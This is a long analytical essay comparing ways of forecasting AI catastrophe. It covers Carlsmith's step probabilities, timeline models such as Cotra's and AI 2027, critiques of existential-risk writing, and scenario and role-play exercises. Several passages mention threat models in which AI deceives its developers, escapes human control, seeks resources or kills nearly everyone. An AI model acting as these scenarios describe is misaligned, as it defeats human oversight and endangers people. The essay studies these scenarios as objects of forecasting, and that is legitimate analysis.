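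Connections between the steps can change the answer even more than leaving out a step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is competent at handling AI, in which case each of four safeguards has a 10% chance of failing. Otherwise each has a 90% chance of failing. Any single safeguard therefore has a 50% chance of failing overall, and multiplying four of these gives a 6.25% chance that all four fail. The true chance is about 33%, because the safeguards tend to fail together.

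Carlsmith, like Cappelen and colleagues, guards against this by asking for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. In the example, those chances are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 33%. But a person has to imagine that the first safeguard has already failed, and then raise their estimate of the chance that the second fails from 50% to 82%. Carlsmith warns that people may find this difficult and treat the steps as less connected than they are.

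### Models of when powerful AI will arrive

Carlsmith's first claim depends on how fast AI will improve, which researchers have modeled separately. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published an influential model based on computing power. Cotra estimated how much computation developers would need to train an AI that could transform the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain and evolution. The model then projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets to find when developers could afford that much computation. The median date was about 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 two years later.

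If developers need 1,000 times more effective computing power than they have, and the amount available grows tenfold every two years, they will have enough in six years. If they need a million times more, it takes 12 years, and if growth is also half as fast, it takes 24. Cotra's comparisons gave requirements that differed by more than ten orders of magnitude, so the choice among them largely determined the date. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from models of this type now fall in the 2030s.

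*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied more on trends in what AI could do. It follows a fictional company month by month. By March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than any human and speeds up research. Superintelligence follows within the year, and in one of the two endings AI kills nearly everyone. Even at publication, the 2027 date was not the authors' average expectation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had a median forecast of 2028.

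One of the models behind the story extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Its accelerating version reflects the idea that doublings might speed up, because an AI that can manage a month-long project may need few new skills for a two-month one. In this version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The table applies that rule to an AI that has to reach tasks of one working month, if the first doubling takes four months.

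| Length of task AI can do at the start | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 30 months | 22 months |
| One second | 77 months | 35 months |

Starting from a far weaker AI delays the forecast date by almost four years if the doubling time is constant, but by about one year if doubling accelerates. The accelerating curve reaches tasks of any length within 40 months, because the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, for a total of 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 40. Assuming acceleration therefore almost guarantees an early date, regardless of the data on present-day AI.

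In a detailed review in June 2025, titotal made this criticism and argued that the forecasters had little evidence for the shape of the curve. titotal also found that a graph they had circulated did not match their own model's curves. Eli Lifland, who had worked on the forecast, acknowledged and corrected some of the errors but still thought acceleration was plausible. In December 2025 the forecasters released a new model, which predicted the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the programming itself.

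Because *AI 2027* included numbers, people can check its early predictions. It predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score that summer was about 75%. In early 2026 its authors judged that the measurable trends had moved at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. If that pace continued, a superhuman programmer would arrive about 35 months after publication, in spring 2028, rather than after 23 months.

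Later evidence from 2026 is more favourable to the forecast. According to METR, the best AI in early 2025 could complete software tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. By May 2026 the figure was just over three hours, which implies a doubling about every four months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between, and two points cannot show whether the doubling is speeding up. Still, this growth is much faster than the average since 2019, a doubling every seven months, so anyone who rejected the forecast for assuming rapid growth was wrong on that point. The forecast's date of March 2027 is still three months away.

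Even if the story's predicted dates prove accurate, they would not confirm its ending, because the time-horizon model covers only programming ability. The story's account of AI deceiving its developers, and of governments failing to stop it, is based on judgement.

### How the methods compare

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that gave a likelihood for extinction, civilisational collapse or the hazards that might cause them. Of these, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or formal argument. Beard and colleagues then rated ten methods from "very low" to "high", and some of their ratings are below.

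| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
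| Structured expert discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the reviewers' informal judgements and do not measure the methods' accuracy. In their most striking example, two groups estimated the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous. Both used the same simple model, which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

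In a published response, Seth Baum separated the chance of an initial event, such as a nuclear war, from the chance that it would be severe enough to end civilisation. If the first is 20% and the second is 5%, the risk is 1%. Engineering methods help mostly with the first number. The second depends on how well survivors would cope, which few people have studied, and on how bad things have to get before recovery becomes impossible, which nobody knows.

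Baum also observed that easier methods generally give worse results, so a better analysis takes more time and money. He thought that only some decisions require probabilities and that researchers shouldn't calculate them as an academic exercise. Beard and colleagues agreed about the trade-off but replied that the field could easily improve in both respects. Their original review had found that many researchers didn't explain their reasoning or state how uncertain they were, although doing so would have taken almost no effort. Baum's point about decisions matters more for AI. A company choosing between two safeguards needs to know which one reduces the risk more, and it can often find that out without knowing the total risk.

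### Improvements with evidence behind them

Outside review has the best record. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the Lewis group found that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its margins of error, and titotal found faults in the *AI 2027* model that its authors then corrected. The critics could not supply a reliable number of their own in either case, but they stopped people from trusting the existing one too much. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to scrutinise all influential AI timeline models in the same way. The workshop's participants added that no organisation should audit a company that also pays it for other services.

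Researchers can also test parts of a model when they cannot test the whole. In a controlled trial, they can give some novice hackers access to an AI system, withhold it from others and compare how many in each group complete a task. If modellers have assumed that AI doubles a novice's chance of success and the two groups do equally well, they have to change that number. The trial cannot show how many people will attempt an attack, or what they will do once defenders respond.

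Recording assumptions makes such corrections possible. Participants at the workshop recommended listing the evidence for every number in a model and how confident the modellers are in that number, then reviewing it when something relevant happens, such as the release of a much more capable AI. The evidence that this makes forecasts more accurate is weaker. Recorded assumptions did let outsiders rerun the *AI 2027* calculations with different values, which is impossible with an unexplained estimate such as 10%.

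Running several models side by side has worked well in weather forecasting. Meteorologists who weighted each model by its past performance got well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unweighted set. Nobody can weight models of AI catastrophe this way, because none has a track record. The models can still be useful if they support the same decision. One might put the yearly damage from AI-assisted crime at $10 million and another at $1 billion, yet in both, better protection against stolen passwords might prevent more of it than any other measure. That agreement is more convincing if the modellers used different experts and data.

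## Assumptions made by those who warn of AI catastrophe and by their critics

Forecasters who build different models can still agree because they share an assumption that none of them has examined. Researchers in technology assessment, which studies the possible effects of new technology to advise decision-makers, look for such assumptions in people's descriptions of a future. They can do this even when nobody can tell whether that future will arrive.

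### Studying the description instead of the future

Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, distinguishes three situations. For next year's electricity demand, planners know enough to make a prediction. For demand in 2050, they can only work with a few scenarios that cover the plausible range. With some new technologies, the possibilities vary so much that nobody can justify choosing a few scenarios. Grunwald argues that analysts can then study the descriptions of the future themselves, which contain their authors' present beliefs, hopes and fears. He calls this approach hermeneutic, meaning based on the interpretation of texts.

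Someone who forecasts that AI will run hospitals by 2040 assumes that regulators will approve it, hospitals will be able to pay for it and patients will tolerate it. Identifying these assumptions doesn't show whether they are true, so an analyst still needs evidence. Nobody can check the forecast for years, but the analyst can find out today how long regulators take to approve medical software.

In a 2007 essay on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how readers can accept an assumption without noticing. A writer begins with "if" a technology becomes possible, then describes consequences so serious that they seem to need attention now. By the end, writer and readers are discussing what to do when the technology arrives and have forgotten that it might not. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional" and worried that imagined problems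 would draw attention away from real ones.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system will become able to escape human control, and a 60% chance of disaster if it does. The overall risk from this route is 6%, but a reader who forgets the condition will remember 60%. Nordmann's objection is a good one against writers who drop the condition, but it is weaker against Carlsmith's six-step calculation, which gives every condition a probability. Reassuring arguments can also lose their conditions. For example, people can easily repeat the claim that society will have decades to adapt and leave out the condition that AI spreads as slowly as electricity did.

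### What 81 papers took for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who have all worked at the Karlsruhe institute, examined academic writing on AI and existential risk in this way. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 results, 45 of them duplicates. They read the abstracts of the other 188, kept 110 papers and later dropped 29 as unsuitable. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81.

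They wanted to know how the papers defined AI, connected it to existential risk, and dealt with time and probability, and which material, economic and social conditions the papers discussed.

Many of the papers compared AI with people, often through contests such as chess and Go. Bareis and colleagues objected that winning a game with fixed rules is little evidence of general ability. A large share of the papers defined dangerous AI by mental states such as consciousness or self-awareness. One author expected AI to develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Authors tended to assume that machines would reach such states, without explaining how. They also tended to switch from discussing AI to discussing AGI without defining AGI. A few avoided the problem. Bajgar and Horenovsky, for example, proposed starting from the rights people want to protect, such as life and property, so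 that the same rules could cover a robot vacuum cleaner and a far more capable system.

Dates and probabilities were very common. Several papers cited a survey by Katja Grace's team, in which experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. Leonard Dung, who later criticised the survival stories, argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make the people who give them look like experts who have measured something. They also think that saying a measure would cut the risk by some percentage implies that people should adopt it.

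Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics that AI development depends on. In one exception, David Thorstad argued that growth in AI's abilities would run into physical limits and falling research productivity. In another, Leggett compared uncontrollable AI to a corporate market that already manipulates people in pursuit of a return on capital. Bareis and colleagues concluded that policymakers should treat these futures as "wishful worries", or problems that "it would be nice to have", and not as priorities.

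### Weaknesses in the review

Bareis and colleagues give almost no counts. They write of "many" papers and "a considerable proportion", so a reader cannot tell whether 20 or 50 of the 81 papers relied on machine consciousness. They have published the list of papers, so someone else could count.

Their finding about consciousness also does not address the arguments that worry people most. Carlsmith's calculation requires AI that makes plans and understands how to gain power, whether or not it feels anything. Grba (2025) makes a similar mistake in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objecting that software built to pursue one goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek resources as a means of achieving it.

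The review came out 16 months after its search was done, so it does not include METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, *AI 2027* or the first results of the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, all from 2025.

Bareis and colleagues' omission of work that the two databases don't index matters more than the date. Sarma and colleagues found that most of the literature on forecasting AGI is in blogs, online forums and research organisations' own reports. One example, Ajeya Cotra's model, projects chip prices and companies' budgets, both among the material conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing. Bareis and colleagues' finding therefore holds for the journals but not for the whole debate. They chose indexed publications because they expected better arguments there, and acknowledge that critics of existential risk also seem to publish elsewhere.

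Critics also make assumptions about numbers. A percentage can seem more authoritative than it is, but that doesn't make it wrong, and words can mislead too. Bareis and colleagues write that nobody can prove or disprove catastrophic AI futures, then judge them too implausible to deserve priority. That judgment is an estimate of likelihood, and nobody can check it because they give no figure.

Critics also treat limits to growth as common sense and rapid growth as speculation, although both are forecasts. Thorstad is right that chips are improving more slowly than they used to. Yet Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, largely because companies bought more chips. Spending cannot grow like that forever, and Bareis and colleagues reasonably complain that authors ignore the possibility of a financial bubble.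 But a limit counts against the warnings only if AI reaches it before becoming dangerous.

### Values inside the definition

Some assumptions concern what is worth protecting. Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk covers the permanent loss of humanity's "potential for desirable future development", and his fuller account equates that potential with reaching the highest possible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that this definition would count a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably not put the two in the same category.

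Later definitions of existential catastrophe leave "potential" open, so nobody can say how much of it has to be lost. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how likely global catastrophes and extinction are separately from whether extinction would be bad and which kinds of society would be good. For example, the probability of a pandemic doesn't depend on anyone's view of space settlement.

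Separating facts from values is good advice, and forecasters have partly followed it. The organisers of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, for example, defined an existential catastrophe by population and economic output. But the separation is harder to maintain when choosing a policy. Cremer and Kemp complained that people who considered AI the greatest danger still recommended safety research instead of delay. This is no longer true of many of them, since Irving and others now want a pause.

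### The same questions for critics

Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for judging warnings about AI. The left column below lists its main questions in simpler words. Most apply equally well to reassurances.

| Question about a warning | Matching question about a reassurance |
|---|---|
| Does the case for rapid progress rest on games and benchmarks? | Does the case against it rest on a few embarrassing mistakes? |
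| Does the author treat human and machine abilities as the same? | Does the author assume that only a humanlike machine could be dangerous? |
| Does the author switch from AI to AGI, and define AGI? | Does the author say what AI would have to do to stop being ordinary? |
| Does more computing power inevitably lead to superhuman ability? | Is today's obstacle permanent? |
| Does the author present the risk as something people can calculate? | Does the author call the risk "speculative" without saying how low it is? |
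| Do metaphors and tone suggest a sudden break? | Do they suggest that nothing much can change? |
| Does the argument cover money, infrastructure, ownership and regulation? | Does it cover rivalry that could push companies to take risks? |
| Who gains if people pay attention to this danger? | Who gains if they don't? |

"AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it counts as normal technologies despite their importance. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products, and both from the slower process in which people adopt the products and organisations rearrange their work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, which missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. They expect the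 full effects of AI to take decades, with people staying in control through familiar means such as audits and monitoring.

The evidence for slow adoption is decent. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of the Danish labour market found minimal effects up to early 2024. However, the tools in both studies are now old, and both sides can explain the results, because a long delay would also be expected early on with a technology that later transforms the economy.

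Slow adoption is reassuring only if harm requires wide use. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts much of the critics' description of AI at work. When a reader with an office job wrote that AI was doing nothing like what Patel claimed, he replied that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and cannot even do a video editor's job. But an AI that is good at the narrow job of AI research could help build a successor that is good at much more, even if no office had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument that this won't happen or that people will notice in time.

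Calling AI normal also involves choosing a reference class. Electricity, computers and the internet took a long time to change how people work, but none could design its own replacement. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined people behind *AI 2027* in publishing a list of views they share. They agreed that AI so far is a normal technology, and that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be normal if it arrived soon. They therefore disagree less about history than about whether such a system is coming.

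Narayanan and Kapoor have made at least one testable prediction. They think people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve at some tasks, so AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction has held so far, but only just, as Metaculus's bots had drawn level with its professional forecasters by summer 2026. If the bots took a clear lead, that would weaken the argument that intelligence beyond the human level gives little extra power.

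Other sceptics think that even AI that could do all AI research would need a decade or more to become far more capable than people, because it would run short of chips, data or ideas. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Patel and a Princeton student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. The data improved mostly because developers filtered text and generated artificial text, which AI researchers can do without new human writing. This weakens the argument that AI would run short of data, but doesn't address the shortage of chips.

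### Present harms as rivals for attention

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch accept that AI carries long-term risks but argue that talk of superintelligence draws money and political attention away from discrimination, working conditions and the power of large companies. They suspect that companies like the subject because it places no burden on them now. They blame this focus on a calculation in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all future generations, outweighs anything that happens to people today.

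Some people do reason that way, but the case for caution doesn't depend on it, since Gowers counted only people alive today when calculating the lives saved. The 1% is still open to dispute, and Müller and Spielkamp are right that it would be a judgement, not a measured frequency.

Researchers can test whether the two concerns compete. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, in which some participants read about AI as an existential threat. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't show how legislators divide their time or how foundations divide their money, which is where Müller and Spielkamp see the competition.

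Müller and Spielkamp also describe their own route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries stop cooperating, and nobody can then deal with existential threats. They call this about as plausible as disaster through misaligned AI. That could be true, but their argument is also a chain of conditions without probabilities, the kind Nordmann warns against.

### Who has to prove what

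Each side tends to think that the other should prove its case. Thorstad argues that the claim of a coming explosion in machine intelligence is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a government should justify any restriction on people's freedom. On the other side, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Müller and Spielkamp quote, write that AI's "effective cognitive labor" is growing more than twentyfold a year. They say that for life to go on as usual, the trends behind that growth would have to "effectively grind to a halt". Many who warn of catastrophe also say that a company building something that might kill people should first show that it won't.

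The two sides start from different ideas of what is normal. Thorstad's normal case is a world in which machines don't suddenly become far more intelligent than people, while MacAskill and Moorhouse treat AI's continued rapid improvement as normal. Both can point to long experience, since the world usually changes slowly and AI has improved quickly for over a decade. Even if growth in the measure MacAskill and Moorhouse use slowed from twentyfold to fivefold a year, it would still rise 125-fold in three years, so they are right that a slowdown alone would not stop the trend. But their measure assumes that the output of AI models can stand in for people's work, which is part of what the critics deny.

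In these arguments about the burden of proof, people confuse how likely a disaster is with what should be allowed. A court requires the prosecution to prove guilt because jailing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Drug regulators require companies to prove safety because patients cannot easily protect themselves. Neither rule is evidence of how many defendants are guilty or how many drugs are harmful. In the same way, a government could require AI companies to prove their systems safe while thinking disaster unlikely, or leave the companies alone while thinking disaster fairly likely. The choice of who must prove the case reflects a judgement about which mistake would be worse, and is not evidence of the size of the risk.

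### What each side would need to see

Sarma and colleagues trace most disagreement about AGI to three cruxes. The observations in the table partly follow their suggestions.

| Crux | Would support a fast course | Would support a slow course |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: will bigger versions of today's systems reach AGI? | Models that cost $10 billion or more to train cope with unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long projects | Test scores rise, but such tasks stay unreliable |
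| Spread: how quickly would AGI change the economy? | Companies reorganise around AI and measured productivity jumps | Use is wide but shallow, even with far better systems |
| Takeoff: how fast would AI improve after matching people at key tasks? | AI does more of the research and progress itself speeds up | AI does more of the research but progress keeps its old pace |

Since Sarma and colleagues wrote, the evidence on AI capability has shifted towards those who expect fast progress. In autumn 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. But Patel reports that Toby Ord thinks AI can prove theorems but has shown very little ability to ask important questions or open up new fields. Sceptics can therefore still argue that if AGI needs a new kind of system, an AI that cannot form new concepts might be unable to invent it.

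Spread is the hardest of the three to settle early. Sarma and colleagues point out that current figures fit both views and that the question may stay open until much more capable systems exist.

The best new evidence concerns takeoff. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites an assessment METR made after three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. Anthropic says that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. METR's finding is more useful because it comes from outside the company and concerns the rate of progress, whereas a lab could give AI more of its work without getting better results.

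Patel expects as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. Research would have to go roughly six times as fast, and a doubling is still far short of that. Patel's forecast will look much stronger if the next assessments find research going three or four times as fast, but if the rate stays at two, the sceptics' argument about bottlenecks will look stronger.

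All three cruxes concern speed. A person could expect fast progress on each and still think the resulting AI would treat people well.

### Informed people who disagree

Patel has been on both sides of the argument. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was confused that some people expected powerful AI soon while also supporting the way companies were training it, skill by skill. Patel thought this method would be pointless if AI were about to learn as people do. By 13 November 2026, Patel expected AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because in two years it had gone from barely managing school mathematics competition problems to solving famous open problems in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI does best, because researchers can quickly test whether a change has worked.

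One critic replied that much of the difficulty lies in choosing what to measure. Patel suggested several measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. These seem adequate for tracking ability, but none of them tests whether an AI will do what people want. An automated laboratory could therefore improve quickly on all of them and learn little about safety.

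Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. Patel says they disagree mainly about the chance that AI will improve itself explosively and become more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

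All three know about the mathematical proofs and the growing use of AI in laboratories. According to Erdil, the disagreement is about whether AI can keep finding ways to use a fixed number of chips more efficiently, with each improvement speeding up the next. A simple model shows why people can differ so much. Suppose AI does all the research, and the software takes six months to become twice as efficient. The same chips can now do twice as much research, but the easy improvements have already been made, so the next doubling takes *k* times as much work and therefore *k*/2 times as long.

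| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last (*k*) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | About 23 months |
| 2 times | 5 years |
| 3 times | About 57 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times more efficient. Someone who thinks *k* is 1.5 should expect an explosion, and someone who thinks it is 3 should expect AI research to slow down, even if they agree about everything AI has done so far. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be highly confident of an explosion.

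Erdil has also changed position. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil thought AGI was about three decades away. The two dates may not refer to the same thing, but the forecast seems to have moved some 15 years closer in 19 months. When sceptics and believers both keep moving their dates earlier, they have probably all been underestimating progress, though this doesn't show how much further the dates still have to move.

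Erdil and Kokotajlo ended with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that will count somewhat against Kokotajlo, though he allows that it could take a year or two longer. An AI that can beat any game on Steam would be little evidence of which of them is right, because both expect at least that much.

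## Scenarios and role-play as ways to find overlooked dangers

In scenario work, participants write scenarios or act them out in a game, hoping to notice a danger that nobody has listed. Arguments about how fast AI will improve, by contrast, are mostly about outcomes that somebody has already described. Finding a missing outcome is useful even before anyone can say how likely it is, because omitting it distorts the probabilities given to the rest.

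### From driving forces to consequences

Herman Kahn and other strategists at the research institute RAND wrote scenarios in the 1950s and 1960s to think through nuclear war, which nobody had fought. The oil company Shell later made the method famous in business. In the early 1970s, its planners described a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped, which happened in 1973. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports that Shell came through the crisis much better than its competitors. But Shell became the standard example because it succeeded, and companies whose scenarios missed the crisis had little reason to publicise them.

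Exercises vary, but Koessler and Schuett describe a common sequence:

1. Choose a question and a date.
2. List the driving forces, which are the events and trends that could change the answer.
3. Take the two most important forces and combine them into four scenarios.
4. Write a story for each scenario.
5. Discuss which risks each story creates or makes worse.
6. Plan responses, and choose warning signs to watch for.

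Suppose an electricity regulator wants to know how AI that finds flaws in software could cause a long power cut by 2030. Its staff list several driving forces, including fuel prices and relations between the major powers. They settle on two: who can use the strongest AI, and how fast electricity companies repair the flaws it finds.

| | Companies repair flaws slowly | Companies repair flaws quickly |
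|---|---|---|
| Anyone can use the strongest AI | Criminals get in through flaws that have been public for months | Attackers turn to old equipment that nobody can update |
| Only approved organisations can use it | Someone steals a company's list of unrepaired flaws | Dozens of companies install the same AI-written repair within hours |

Writing a scenario can reveal a danger in combining restricted AI with quick repairs, which otherwise looks like the safest option. In one such scenario, an AI finds a serious flaw in widely used control software one morning in January 2029 and writes a repair. Forty companies install it by evening. The repair contains a mistake that matters only when electricity demand is very high, and on the coldest night of the winter it shuts down substations in five regions at once. Neighbouring regions cannot help because they have lost power too.

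The regulator now knows of a danger caused by a defence. It can ask companies to install repairs in stages and track how many install the same one on the same day, but it still has no idea how likely the scenario is.

Koessler and Schuett warn that the method gives no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. A team that had picked fuel prices and foreign relations would probably have missed the faulty repair. They also find little evidence that scenarios written this way come true, and advise companies not to treat them as predictions.

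### How detail inflates probabilities

People often treat scenarios as predictions, because a detailed story feels more likely than a vague one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and break off relations with the United States. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

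Dividing one event into many stories has a similar effect, as it did when researchers split up the reasons a car might not start. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise in which Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for this simple question added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then gave them more specific futures that combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness, and their probabilities for these added up to 158% on average.

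Tetlock had divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but in this exercise they did worse, with an average total of 209%. According to a review of the same research on the economics site Econlib (2006), the experts raised their probabilities for events that then failed to happen, and foxes who specialised in the subject were the most prone to this. Hedgehogs were less prone to it because they tended to scoff at odd possibilities.

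Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% still leaves them distorted. Suppose a fox starts with a 30% chance that Canada breaks up. After the fox goes through the detailed futures, the probabilities total 105% for those with a break-up and 104% for those without one. Dividing everything by 2.09 brings the total to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now about 50%. According to Collins, this kind of adjustment left the foxes less accurate than before the exercise, and no better than the hedgehogs.

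Canada is a debatable test. Quebec's voters rejected separation in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so a forecaster who had moved to 50% was hardly foolish. The totals are stronger evidence, because a total of 209% is wrong whatever happened in Quebec.

Intelligence analysts also assign too much probability to a possibility when it is divided into parts. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that the average error in their probabilities fell by 61% when researchers first made each analyst's numbers consistent and then averaged them across analysts. This is compatible with Tetlock's result, because the researchers started with inconsistent numbers, while Tetlock's foxes had given consistent answers before anyone showed them the scenarios. It is therefore worth correcting detailed estimates once people have made them, but asking the simple question first may make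 correction unnecessary.

### Does it broaden thinking or improve decisions?

Better instructions seem to prevent much of the harm. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability, or to no training. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and draw decision trees, and warned them against predicting too much change or letting probabilities add up to more than 100%. The probability training taught them to look for base rates and average several estimates.

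Both kinds of training helped, but probability training helped more. The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the first week of a question. Lower scores are better, and the scale runs from 0 to 2 because Mellers and colleagues added up the errors for every possible answer.

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters working alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
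| Forecasters in teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

This is good evidence that people can learn to use scenarios without losing accuracy, at least on questions that stay open for about three months. It cannot show whether scenarios help people find overlooked events, because the organisers had written the possible answers in advance.

There is less evidence on how scenario exercises affect decisions. In a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, management students who went through a full scenario exercise were less influenced by how a problem was worded. This benefit is small compared with noticing a catastrophe that everyone else has missed. Collins concludes that Tetlock's exercise confused the foxes and did not make the hedgehogs, who arguably needed it most, more open-minded.

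Much of the trouble comes from using one exercise both to show that something is possible and to judge how likely it is. A single story in which each step could follow from the last is enough to show possibility, but judging likelihood means comparing that story with all the ways things could go differently, and a vivid story makes those harder to keep in mind. The electricity regulator could ask one group to write scenarios and another, which has not read them, to estimate the chance of *any* power cut of that size by 2030. If the second group says 4%, the regulator can divide that 4% among the scenarios, and adding more scenarios will not raise the total. If a scenario reveals a cause that the second group had not considered, the group may have good reason to raise its estimate, but it has to defend the increase openly.

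### Avin's case for role-play

Scenario writers usually decide what every government and company in the story will do. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the stories would be more useful if people played those parts against one another. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), an updated survey of the available methods, compares role-play with the alternatives.

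Novelists and film-makers imagine freely and reach large audiences, but they have to entertain, they prefer robots to invisible software, and nobody holds them responsible for misleading people. An expert in one field can argue carefully and still predict badly, because the future also depends on matters outside that field. Surveys record what people believe but not why, and everyone surveyed may be wrong in the same way. Trends in data are hard to dispute but can miss sudden changes. Workshops bring experts and the public together but take a lot of time and money.

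Avin concludes that people pay too little attention to role-play that is realistic, uses data and mixes different kinds of participants. Such a game can combine the other methods. For example, trend data can set the starting position, and an economist and an engineer can each point out mistakes in their own subject as the story develops. Avin admits that gaps in the players' knowledge can derail a session and that much depends on the person running it. He also helps to design and run such a game, so he has an interest in the conclusion. His comparison rests on judgement and examples, and nobody has tried the methods on the same problem and counted what each one found.

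One experimental result supports the use of role-play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. The researchers gave people disguised descriptions of real disputes, such as a nurses' pay claim and a company takeover, and asked them to choose the actual decision from a short list. Those who tried to imagine themselves in the parties' positions were right about a third of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of students acted out the same disputes, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

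Those students knew who the parties were, what they wanted and which outcomes were possible. Anyone running a game about AI in 2032 has to invent most of this. The result is therefore a good reason to use role-play to predict how rivals will respond to each other, but a much weaker reason to trust what it suggests about a technology that nobody has built.

### Forty-three games of *Intelligence Rising*

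Avin's game is called *Intelligence Rising*. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 sessions, totalling almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and elsewhere. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. At least 39 of the sessions included people who worked on AI or AI policy, or were training to.

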